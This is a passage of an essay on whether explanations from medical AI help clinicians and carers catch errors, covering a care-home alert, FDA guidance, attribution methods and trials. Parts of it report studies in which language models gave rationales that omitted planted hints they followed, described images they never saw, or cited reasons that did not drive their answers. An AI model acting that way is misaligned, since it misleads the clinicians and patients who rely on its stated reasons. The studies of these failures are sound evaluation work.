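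Adding information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared each answer with several other answers to the same problem and pointed out doubtful steps in the rewritten reasoning. This raised the scores by 0.02 to 0.08 but did not consistently help with factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked every claim, and the rewritten text included a note beside each claim that was false or impossible to verify. This raised the scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

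The second method needs a checker that is more reliable than the original model, and a mistaken note could mislead the reader. Zhu and colleagues did not test medical questions, but their results fit Fok and Weld's argument, because tidier wording gives a reader nothing new to compare with the answer.

### Seven checks

A clinician or carer can compare an AI system's output with the patient, the record or a guideline. An explanation can support seven checks of this kind. Each requires information on the screen and information that the clinician or carer already has or can find out.

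| Check | What the explanation must show | What the reader must know or find out |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs right and complete? | Each reading, its date and source, and any missing readings | The patient's true readings, or how to take them again |
| Does the tool suit this patient? | Whom the manufacturer designed it for and tested it on | The patient's age, illnesses and place of care |
| Does the cited source support the advice? | A link to the passage, with its date or version | How to read the source, and whether the patient fits it |
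| Do the steps follow? | Every step from the inputs to the output | Enough medicine or arithmetic to spot a bad step |
| How uncertain is the output? | How often similar outputs were right for similar patients | How much risk is acceptable in this decision |
| What did the tool leave out? | Everything that the tool takes into account | Relevant facts that are not on that list |
| What would change the output? | The result with a different input | Which inputs are doubtful |

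Wrong inputs can be easy to catch if the screen displays the readings themselves. A care worker who sees "52.4 kg, typed in on Monday; 58.6 kg the week before" instead of only "Weight down 6.2 kg" can tell which number to question. Missing inputs are harder to notice, so the screen has to list them, as the ImmunoScore screen does when albumin is unavailable.

A clinician or carer needs to know where a tool performs badly to judge whether it suits a patient. If the screen at the eye clinic showed a warning that the program is much less accurate for patients with cataracts, the nurse could ask a specialist to look at those patients' photographs.

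A cited source needs several checks. If a model advises against nitrofurantoin and cites a guideline, the GP has to confirm that the guideline exists, find its kidney function threshold and compare that with the patient's latest result. The patient's daughter could open the link and perhaps find the threshold, but she might not know which blood result to compare it with. Even if everything matches, the guideline supports only avoiding nitrofurantoin, so the GP still needs a reason to accept the antibiotic the model suggests instead.

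Some steps are simple enough for anyone to check. A program might calculate a child's dose of paracetamol as 15 mg per kg × 12 kg = 180 mg. A parent can check the weight and the multiplication but has to trust the figure of 15 mg. No one at the bedside can check the ImmunoScore's steps.

A system's track record is a better guide to uncertainty than its own confidence. In the Japanese nursing-home study, about one in eight alerts was correct, although such a figure can't show which alerts are false.

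Clinicians and carers cannot see that a program has left something out unless the screen shows what it reads. The program that assesses Mrs Hale does not read her prescriptions, so its assessment does not account for her higher dose of diuretics. Her GP can notice this only if the screen lists the program's sources of information.

If an explanation shows what would change the output, the reader knows which check is worth making. A care worker who sees that a weight of 58.4 kg would bring the score down to 34 knows that weighing Mrs Hale could show whether the alert should stand. But the calculation shows only how the program responds to its inputs. A slower pulse might also lower the score, and that would not mean that a drug to slow her pulse would make her safer.

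### The alert in the care worker's hands

The care worker can check all three factors on the alert. The scales read 58.4 kg, he knows how much Mrs Hale ate because he cleared her plates, and he can take her pulse again. He can also add that she chatted as usual while he helped her dress, which is information the program lacks.

If the screen stated that the tool was unsuitable for residents receiving end-of-life care, he could confirm that she was not one of them. He could not judge whether the manufacturer had tested it on enough people with heart failure. The tool cites no source for him to open, and he cannot see how it calculates the risk. Even if the screen showed how much each factor counted, he would not know how much it should count.

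He would understand a track record of one correct alert in eight, but he should not have to decide alone whether a one-in-eight chance of illness is small enough to ignore. If he can enter the new weight, the program will recalculate the score and withdraw the alert. He has shown that the large weight loss in the alert was an error, but the other two factors still hold, so he should keep watching her.

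### The same alert in the GP's two minutes

The GP knows what a loss of six kilos could mean. She can recognise that the tool has ignored the diuretics, judge whether heart failure makes the tool less suitable and weigh the chance of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real illness. With enough time, she could also study the manufacturer's test results.

The clinician may have two minutes between patients, and she can't see the scales. Her medical knowledge made the weight loss seem credible, but it could also help her doubt the alert. A loss of 6.2 kg is more than a tenth of Mrs Hale's weight, or about six litres if it were all fluid. An 86-year-old who lost that much in a week would probably look very unwell, yet Mrs Hale's NEWS2 score is only 1.

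The GP might not get that far in two minutes. Her quickest check is to ask the care worker to weigh Mrs Hale again. Asking takes a few seconds, and the weighing takes him five minutes. The alert should include that request so that he can do it before he rings.

### What the carer's explanation should contain

A screen for the care worker should therefore put the things he can check first and tell him what to do about the rest. For Mrs Hale, it might read:

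- "Weight: 52.4 kg, typed in on Monday. Last week: 58.6 kg. Please weigh her again and enter the result."
- "If her weight has not changed, this alert will clear."
- "Also counted: less than half of meals eaten on two of the last three days; pulse 92, usually 80."
- "This program does not know about changes to her medicines or how she seems to you today."
- "In tests in similar homes, about one alert in eight was correct."
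- "Call 999 now if she is struggling to breathe, has chest pain or is hard to wake. Do not stop to weigh her."
- "Ring the GP today if the weight loss is real or she is not herself, even if the alert clears. Give her new weight, her pulse and what has changed."

The manufacturer could include the line about accuracy only if it had tested the program in similar homes. A clinician would need to set the instructions on when to call for help. Those instructions can't depend on the score alone, because a corrected score could falsely reassure the care worker. The last line also gives him words to use with the GP.

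The GP's version could be shorter, with the repeated weight at the top, then the recent change in diuretics and a link to the test results. It would take a trial in care homes to find out whether either screen helps people catch more errors.

### The American exemption for software that professionals can check

American law treats a professional's ability to check software as a reason to regulate it less. Under a 2016 amendment, the U.S. Code excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

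1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them.

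Software that meets all four criteria falls outside FDA device oversight, so the professional's review largely takes the place of the regulator's. The fourth criterion concerns what the software is for and does not require evidence that professionals catch wrong recommendations.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. For the fourth, it recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain the inputs and how good the data must be. Developers should also describe how they built and tested the software, including the data and study results, so that a professional can judge whether it suits her patients. The output should include relevant facts about the individual patient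 and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

These recommendations support most of the seven checks, but they do not include showing what would change the output. The FDA also advises developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. It accepts other ways of meeting the criterion and suggests that some developers may need to test usability.

Its examples show how much detail a program should give. One program suggests follow-up for people with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily steps. It meets the fourth criterion because it displays those inputs, compares the patient with similar people and reports days with missing step counts. Another, trained on 100,000 cases, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or the main factors behind its recommendations, and it gives too little detail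 about the data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her patients. A third ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies. It fails because the doctor can't open the full reports or see which studies best match her patient.

The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional must decide. Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA says urgency also makes automation bias worse. A program that uses routine facts to estimate someone's future risk of a heart attack or similar event may therefore avoid device regulation, while one that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours may not.

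Sepsis alarms and alerts based on hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings are devices for this reason, among others. In the United States, Mrs Hale's alert, with its 24-hour prediction, would almost certainly count as a device even if only her GP received it. The boundary is still vague. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

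The guidance is more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This makes sense when the alternatives are plainly unsuitable, but a doctor who sees one option has less help noticing when the software has wrongly ruled out another. In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) say the guidance relaxes key device requirements and argue that research has to keep up with deployment.

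Tools for patients and caregivers don't qualify for the exemption. The FDA defines a health care professional as someone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. Relatives and care workers without such a credential don't meet this definition. A program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes to use at home is therefore a device, however clearly it explains its calculations.

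In principle, this gives carers more protection because it keeps their tools under device law, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements for some software it considers low-risk. The guidance gives detailed recommendations about what professionals should be able to review, but none for carers.

Language models have renewed the debate over who should do the checking. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images, and invited comments. Groups representing healthcare providers have since lobbied the agency to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is persuasive for a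 model's general accuracy, which no GP can test between appointments. But although a manufacturer can design the software to flag an unlikely weight for Mrs Hale, someone in the home still has to weigh her.

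## Whether the explanation reflects what the system did

The care worker could find the error in Mrs Hale's alert because the screen listed the weight that had caused it. If the screen had shown the same score of 78 but listed only the other two factors, the missed meals and the faster pulse, he would have checked both and found them correct. Checking carefully would have made him more confident in a false alert, and he would have had no reason to fetch the scales.

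Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output, and plausibility is how reasonable it seems to its reader. The shortened list is plausible, because frail people often eat less and have a faster pulse when becoming ill, but it is unfaithful because it omits the factor that raised the score most. A faithful explanation can also look implausible. For example, the odd white cell entry on the ImmunoScore screen may accurately report how the model treats that count.

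A doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether an explanation is plausible, but judging whether it is faithful requires an experiment on the system, such as changing an input to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Fok and Weld are right that an unfaithful explanation can still lead a GP to a decisive blood result, but it is much less likely to help when the fault lies in something it never mentions.

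### Shapley values

Many lists of factors, including the ImmunoScore's, use Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. For a risk score, the inputs are the team, and the winnings are the difference between this patient's score and the average score. The share of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

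n is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs other than i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the program's average score when only those inputs are known. The last bracket is the change in that average when input i joins the group. The first bracket gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs could join.

Suppose a simpler version of Mrs Hale's program used only her weight change and her meals.

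| Inputs known | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Weight change only | 60 |
| Meals only | 32 |
| Both | 78 |

Adding the weight first adds 40 points (from 20 to 60), and adding it after the meals adds 46 (from 32 to 78). Its Shapley value is the average, 43. The meals add 12 or 18 points, depending on the order, so their value is 15. The two values total 58, the difference between 20 and 78.

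The software usually finds the score with an input missing by filling the gap with values from other people and averaging the results. This can create combinations of values that rarely occur in real patients. Also, 22 inputs form more than four million possible groups, so most software uses shortcuts or estimates.

The 43 points don't show whether the weight was correct, because a typing mistake gets the same share as a real loss. Nor do they show that weight loss causes deterioration. For example, a program might give a high share to the use of a portable X-ray machine, which doesn't make patients ill but is used for those too sick to leave their beds. The total can't be used to check the score either, because the shares always add up, even when the score is badly wrong.

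### LIME

LIME, another common method, explains a single output by approximating how the program behaves on similar records. It makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record and runs each through the program. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and presents that formula as the explanation. For Mrs Hale, the formula might show that each further kilo lost adds about seven points.

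This works because a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. Further from the original case, the formula may be badly wrong. Suppose the program also raises the score when residents gain weight, because weight gain can be a sign of fluid retention in people with heart failure. A formula fitted around a resident who has lost weight would then imply that weight gain always lowers the score. The result also depends on how much the copies differ from the original, and there is no natural setting for that difference.

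*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that both methods highlight the inputs that most influenced a prediction, but not the associations the model has learned. A reader who sees "weight" at the top of a list may think of a sensible medical explanation that has nothing to do with the model.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method for image-reading networks, measures how strongly the patterns the network detects in each part of an image affect the score for a label, and colours the most influential parts. The map shows where those parts are but not what the network detected there. If a network labels the shadow of a nipple as a lung nodule, a perfectly faithful map will highlight the shadow. A radiologist may recognise the mistake, but a relative who sees a red patch on a lung would not.

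Researchers began to expose unreliable maps in the late 2010s. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces the numbers a network learned in training with random ones. This erases whatever the network learned about disease, so a map that depends on that learning should change. A second test retrains the network on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the network's learned numbers or its training data.

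*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. A failure on one set of images therefore doesn't show that a method will fail on others.

Passing the randomisation test doesn't make a map useful for catching errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and in Hanoi. Grad-CAM passed the test on both networks. The researchers then compared its maps with radiologists' markings of 520 findings at Stanford. The hottest point fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with one network and 38.1% with the other.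 When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the area 88.8% of the time. The researchers cite earlier work that also found heat maps less accurate than radiologists.

Results varied greatly between findings. For the better network, the hottest point was in the right place for 96% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. A map that misses may still be faithful. If the network relied on a label in the corner of the film, a faithful map would point there, which could be a useful warning.

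Chapagai and colleagues therefore tested whether a misplaced map was a sign that a network's flag was wrong. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. For each flag, the researchers measured how concentrated the map was on the chest rather than elsewhere in the picture. At the training hospital, this measure scored 0.48 and 0.52 for telling right flags from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. A simpler measure, the distance between the network's score and its cut-off, reached 0.65 and 0.66.

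The map measure did better in Hanoi for one network, at 0.62, but the simpler measure still beat it. Keeping only the half of the flags with the highest scores would have cut the share of wrong flags there from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would have cut it to 50%. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice that a map highlights the wrong part of a lung. But the results suggest that clinicians can't count on a map to highlight the wrong place whenever the network is wrong.

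The researchers add that, for some kinds of network, a map of this type is an exact rearrangement of the score. It is completely faithful to how the system produced the score, but it provides no independent evidence that the score is correct.

Tests of faithfulness can also mislead, because their results can depend on how they remove parts of the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared heat-map methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed the parts that each map ranked as most important and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. When they painted those parts black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random ranking scored 0.355 (lower is better), so the map seemed barely better than chance. When they instead excluded the same parts from the network's calculation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored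 0.512.

This is probably because black squares make a scan unlike the network's training data, which distorts its output wherever the squares are placed. In one cancer case shown in the paper, every map designed to explain a particular label highlighted the tumour, yet the methods that produced these maps differed considerably in the faithfulness tests. The network was right on only 57% of scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate networks. The warning about test design probably applies more widely.

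### Why a written rationale is another output

A language model produces text piece by piece through numerical calculation. If a GP asks why it advised against nitrofurantoin, the model runs again and produces text that fits the question and the conversation so far, without looking up a log of the earlier calculation. The rationale is therefore a further output and can contain errors of its own.

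Many models write out reasoning before they answer, which is called chain of thought. These steps can affect the answer, because the model reads them as it continues. But the answer may also depend on calculations that never appear in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced how one model added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation resembled looking up the rough answer to "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

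Barez and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it identifies all the factors that made an important difference and correctly describes how they led to the answer. It doesn't have to report every calculation. They also used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 relied on the written steps as an account of how the model worked.

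A model's explanation can describe evidence the model never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025 about images without supplying any. On average, every model confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it often named serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive a frightening diagnosis with a detailed description of a mole the model never saw.

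They also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions. Without any images, it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on new questions from the same set, apparently by exploiting patterns in the wording. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) similarly found models that answered image questions correctly but justified their answers with invented visual findings.

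### Removing the cited reasons

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested whether the clinical concepts in a model's explanation affected its answer. The test used 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, each describing a patient and offering five answers. Two of the six models tested, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B, specialise in medicine. The other four were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. All six are smaller or older than the strongest models now available.

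Each model answered a question and cited five clinical concepts as its main reasons. The researchers then asked the question five more times, each time with only one of the concepts deleted. If the answer changed, they counted the deleted concept as causal.

One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose an answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition. Its answer stayed the same when the researchers deleted the unusual facial features or the mother's substance use, but changed when they deleted the heart defect. Of the five concepts the model cited, they counted the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function as causal. The last two look like the model's conclusions rather than facts about the baby, so it is unclear what deleting them involved.

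Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts were causal, or slightly more than one in five. The average ranged from 13% for MiniMax to 33% for DeepSeek. The results also differed by type of concept:

| Type of concept cited | Share that changed the answer when deleted |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | 19.2% |
| Disease processes | 21.2% |
| Diagnostic tests and findings | 26.1% |
| Treatments | 31.1% |
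| Anatomy | 31.8% |

The figure for symptoms comes from 156 concepts and the figure for anatomy from 170. Automatic rules sorted the concepts and may have misplaced some, so the exact order is uncertain. The low figure for symptoms matters for carers because symptoms are often the only part of an explanation they can check. A daughter may confirm that her father is confused, as the explanation states, but his confusion may not have influenced the answer.

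Accuracy didn't reveal the problem because an exam score depends only on the chosen letter. MiniMax was right 83% of the time but had the lowest share of causal concepts. When answers were correct, 21.2% of the cited concepts were causal, compared with 39.8% when they were wrong. Consistency didn't reveal the problem either. The more often a model repeated its answer to a question, the fewer of its cited concepts tended to be causal (a correlation of −0.47). A second model would be little help in checking the reasons, because pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts.

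I am cautious about the finding that correct and consistent answers have worse explanations. If a model alternates between two answers, its answer will sometimes change by chance after a concept is deleted, and the study would count that concept as causal. Easy questions also contain several clues to the same answer. If fever, cough and a cloudy X-ray all point to pneumonia, deleting the cough may change nothing even though the model used all three. Both effects make the explanations for confident, correct answers look less faithful than they are.

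The 23.3% is therefore best read as the share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer, not the share the model used. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that remaining clues can distort the measure. Their broader conclusion still stands, since a model can be accurate and consistent while giving reasons that make no difference to its answers.

### Other tests on medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 exam questions. Removing the text behind a single reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. This test has the same problem with overlapping clues, but another of their experiments avoids it. They added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other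 two almost never did.

Medical records contain false hints similar to those in exam questions. For example, a wrong diagnosis can pass from one clinic note to the next until it looks like established history. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added either invented evidence or a bare assertion of a wrong answer to 8,627 questions. GPT-5.4, the strongest of their three models, chose the wrong option 21% of the time when given the invented evidence and 49% of the time when given the assertion.

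They also checked whether the models mentioned the false sentence, using a subset of 1,153 questions. The two models with visible reasoning mentioned it in their reasoning in 81% to 98% of cases, but the final responses of all three models left out the bare assertion 73% to 93% of the time. Companies usually withhold the full reasoning of their leading models, so a GP would see only the response. When a response left out the assertion, the model had adopted the wrong answer in 61% to 88% of cases.

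*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses to every version of a question to take more account of chance. It measured how much each fact affected the answers and how often the explanations cited it, then calculated the correlation between the two. A perfectly faithful model would score 1. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error.

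In one question, a 19-year-old with signs of anorexia collapses at cheerleading practice. Claude's choice of long-term treatment depended most on the fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival, but its explanations never mentioned this. They almost always cited her blood pressure and pulse, which had much less effect. A doctor who checked those readings would have found them correct but learned little about why Claude recommended that treatment.

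In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any short account of a huge calculation has to omit something. In their tests on general questions, many explanations that failed to mention a hint passed other tests of faithfulness. When they collected 16 explanations from one small model, the chance that at least one would mention a hint from a "professor" was close to 90%. Collecting more explanations made little difference for hints hidden in the formatting.

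This is a fair criticism of tests that only check whether an explanation mentions the hint. But a GP normally reads only one explanation. If the model copied a wrong diagnosis from an old letter and the explanation leaves that out, it hides the error from the GP, whether we call the explanation unfaithful or incomplete.

All these medical studies infer the model's reasons from its behaviour. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found no clinical study that compared a model's internal calculations with its written reasoning.

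### Models that people can read

A model simple enough to read avoids the problem, because its working is the explanation. Barez and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that high-stakes decisions should rely on such models instead of explanations added to opaque ones. A readable version of Mrs Hale's alert might be a chart that gives 12 points for her age and heart failure, 14 for poor meals, 8 for a raised pulse and 44 for losing more than 5 kg in a week, for a total of 78. After weighing her again, the care worker could cross out the 44 and see that the remaining 34 points were well below the alert level of 60.

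The chart would not have revealed the typing mistake, and it doesn't show why weight loss is worth 44 points. Readability also depends on the reader. Afroogh and colleagues note that a model can be clear to its developers but opaque to doctors or patients. A chart with 500 entries would be opaque to almost everyone, even if each entry were simple.

The main objection to readable models is that they may be less accurate, although the loss is probably small for tables of vital signs and blood results. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so one of them may be simple. Readable models are harder to build for scans, because nobody can write down a short list of measurements that captures everything a radiologist sees.

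Language models currently lose a lot of performance when they are made easier to trace. Barez and colleagues describe attempts to do this by removing most of a model's internal connections. The resulting models performed worse, and matching an ordinary model would require a much larger one, which is impractical at present. A hospital therefore can't buy a tool for open-ended questions that is both easy to trace and as capable as today's best chatbots.

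Comparing an opaque model and a readable one on accuracy alone may lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the opaque model is right for 920 of 1,000 patients and the readable one for 900. If staff correct 5 of the opaque model's 80 errors and 30 of the readable model's 100, without rejecting any correct outputs, the final results are right for 925 patients with the opaque model and 930 with the readable one. If seeing the readable model's working helps staff correct only 10 of its errors, its total is 910 and the opaque model is better.

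## Do explanations of scans and risk scores help clinicians catch errors?

Only experiments with clinicians can show how many of a system's errors an explanation helps them correct. These experiments need to measure clinicians' accuracy separately for cases where the system is right and cases where it is wrong, because an explanation can make clinicians more accurate overall while making them worse at catching the system's errors.

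### How accuracy can rise while error detection falls

Suppose an AI system checks X-rays from 200 patients for fractures and is right about 160 patients. One group of clinicians sees only the system's answers, and a similar group also sees heat maps.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 128 of 160 | 152 of 160 |
| Wrong answers followed | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
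| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 91% |
| Clinicians' accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| Error detection rate | 50% | 25% |

On a yes-or-no question, a clinician who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one. The first group is therefore correct for 148 patients (128 + 20) and the second for 162 (152 + 10). But the error detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject or correct, is 50% in the first group and only 25% in the second.

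The second group does better overall because it follows the AI more often and the AI is usually right. It accepts 24 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. A manufacturer could truthfully report that the explanations improved accuracy, even though a hospital relying on them to catch errors would miss 10 more.

The gain could also disappear at another hospital. Suppose the system was right about only 100 of 200 patients there, and clinicians followed its right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Clinicians would then be right about 130 patients without explanations and 120 with them.

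A trial should report how many correct outputs clinicians reject as well as how many errors they catch, because a clinician who rejects every output catches every error. In the example, explanations reduce the number of correct outputs rejected from 32 to 8, which is a real benefit.

Trust is a worse substitute, because it can rise whether or not the system deserves it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer, for example by including cases the AI had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

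An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, also found that explanations were associated with higher trust in AI in four of seven imaging studies. But clinicians' attitudes can differ from their behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 doctors surveyed agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Across the types of explanation tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

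### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested heat maps in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) or some combination of these.

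The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone. They asked each clinician to judge two cases without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model they had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over.

| What clinicians saw | Approximate accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points |
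|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | 64% | −9.1 |

With heat maps, clinicians recovered about two of the eleven points they lost with the biased models, but this difference could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse with heat maps to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is therefore still possible, but even 7.2 points would not have made up the whole loss.

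This test favoured heat maps in one respect, because the biased models' flaws were visible on the maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for these models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age. In one case the map clearly marked areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

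According to The Hospitalist, the researchers divided the number of correct diagnoses by the total number of assessments. They did not report an error detection rate. A biased prediction about pneumonia may have appeared beside a reasonable one about heart failure, so the table could understate how often clinicians accepted incorrect predictions.

### Boxes and comparison images

In a trial published in Radiology in 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They gave 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each, with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six and wrong for two.

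Some doctors saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supported the advice. Others saw what the researchers called global explanations, which placed the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Other researchers call similar explanations example-based. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds to resemble those of a good system.

When the AI's advice was right, doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 92.8% of readings with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, they did so in only 23.6% of readings with boxes (45 of 191) and 26.1% with comparison images (62 of 238), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all readings, accuracy was about 76% with boxes and 71% with comparison images, and that advantage came entirely from cases in which the AI was right.

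Doctors spent about 19 seconds considering advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with comparison images. They also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Doctors who saw boxes did not report significantly greater confidence or rate the advice as significantly more useful, which suggests they were unaware of the effect.

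Whether doctors caught the AI's error depended much more on the particular error than on the type of explanation. Doctors gave the correct diagnosis in 24 of 45 readings when the AI misread pneumonia as congestion of the lung's veins, but in only 8 of 58 when it misread a broken rib as a lung nodule. A trial with more errors like the first would make any explanation look safer.

Every doctor in this trial saw an explanation, so the trial can't show whether boxes or comparison images are better than no explanation. Gaube and colleagues had compared advice with and without explanations in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023). Doctors who were not radiologists became more accurate when correct advice came with an explanation, while radiologists did not. This finding doesn't show whether explanations help doctors reject incorrect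 advice.

### Unsafe doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for 16 patients with sepsis described on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw no advice. For others they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, or an AI's doses, either alone or with a list of the most important factors.

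The AI's doses alone shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with no advice, and the doses with the list of factors shifted them by 85 ml an hour. The average shift in vasopressor doses was the same with and without the list. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice.

The list therefore had no detectable influence of its own. But nobody knows the best doses for such patients, so the study could not measure how often doctors caught errors. Nagendran and colleagues also mention a study of a psychiatric prescribing tool that did include deliberately poor recommendations, and explanations did not prevent users from being misled by them.

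The same research team later ran a study that included AI-recommended doses most specialists would consider dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients and chose doses before seeing the AI's recommendation. Four of the recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

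Four explanations appeared on the screen with each recommendation. One listed the most important factors, another showed how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, and a third described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. The fourth showed the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop a recommendation that a machine was about to carry out. The doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Asking for help would probably have prevented the harm, but it depends on a senior doctor being available.

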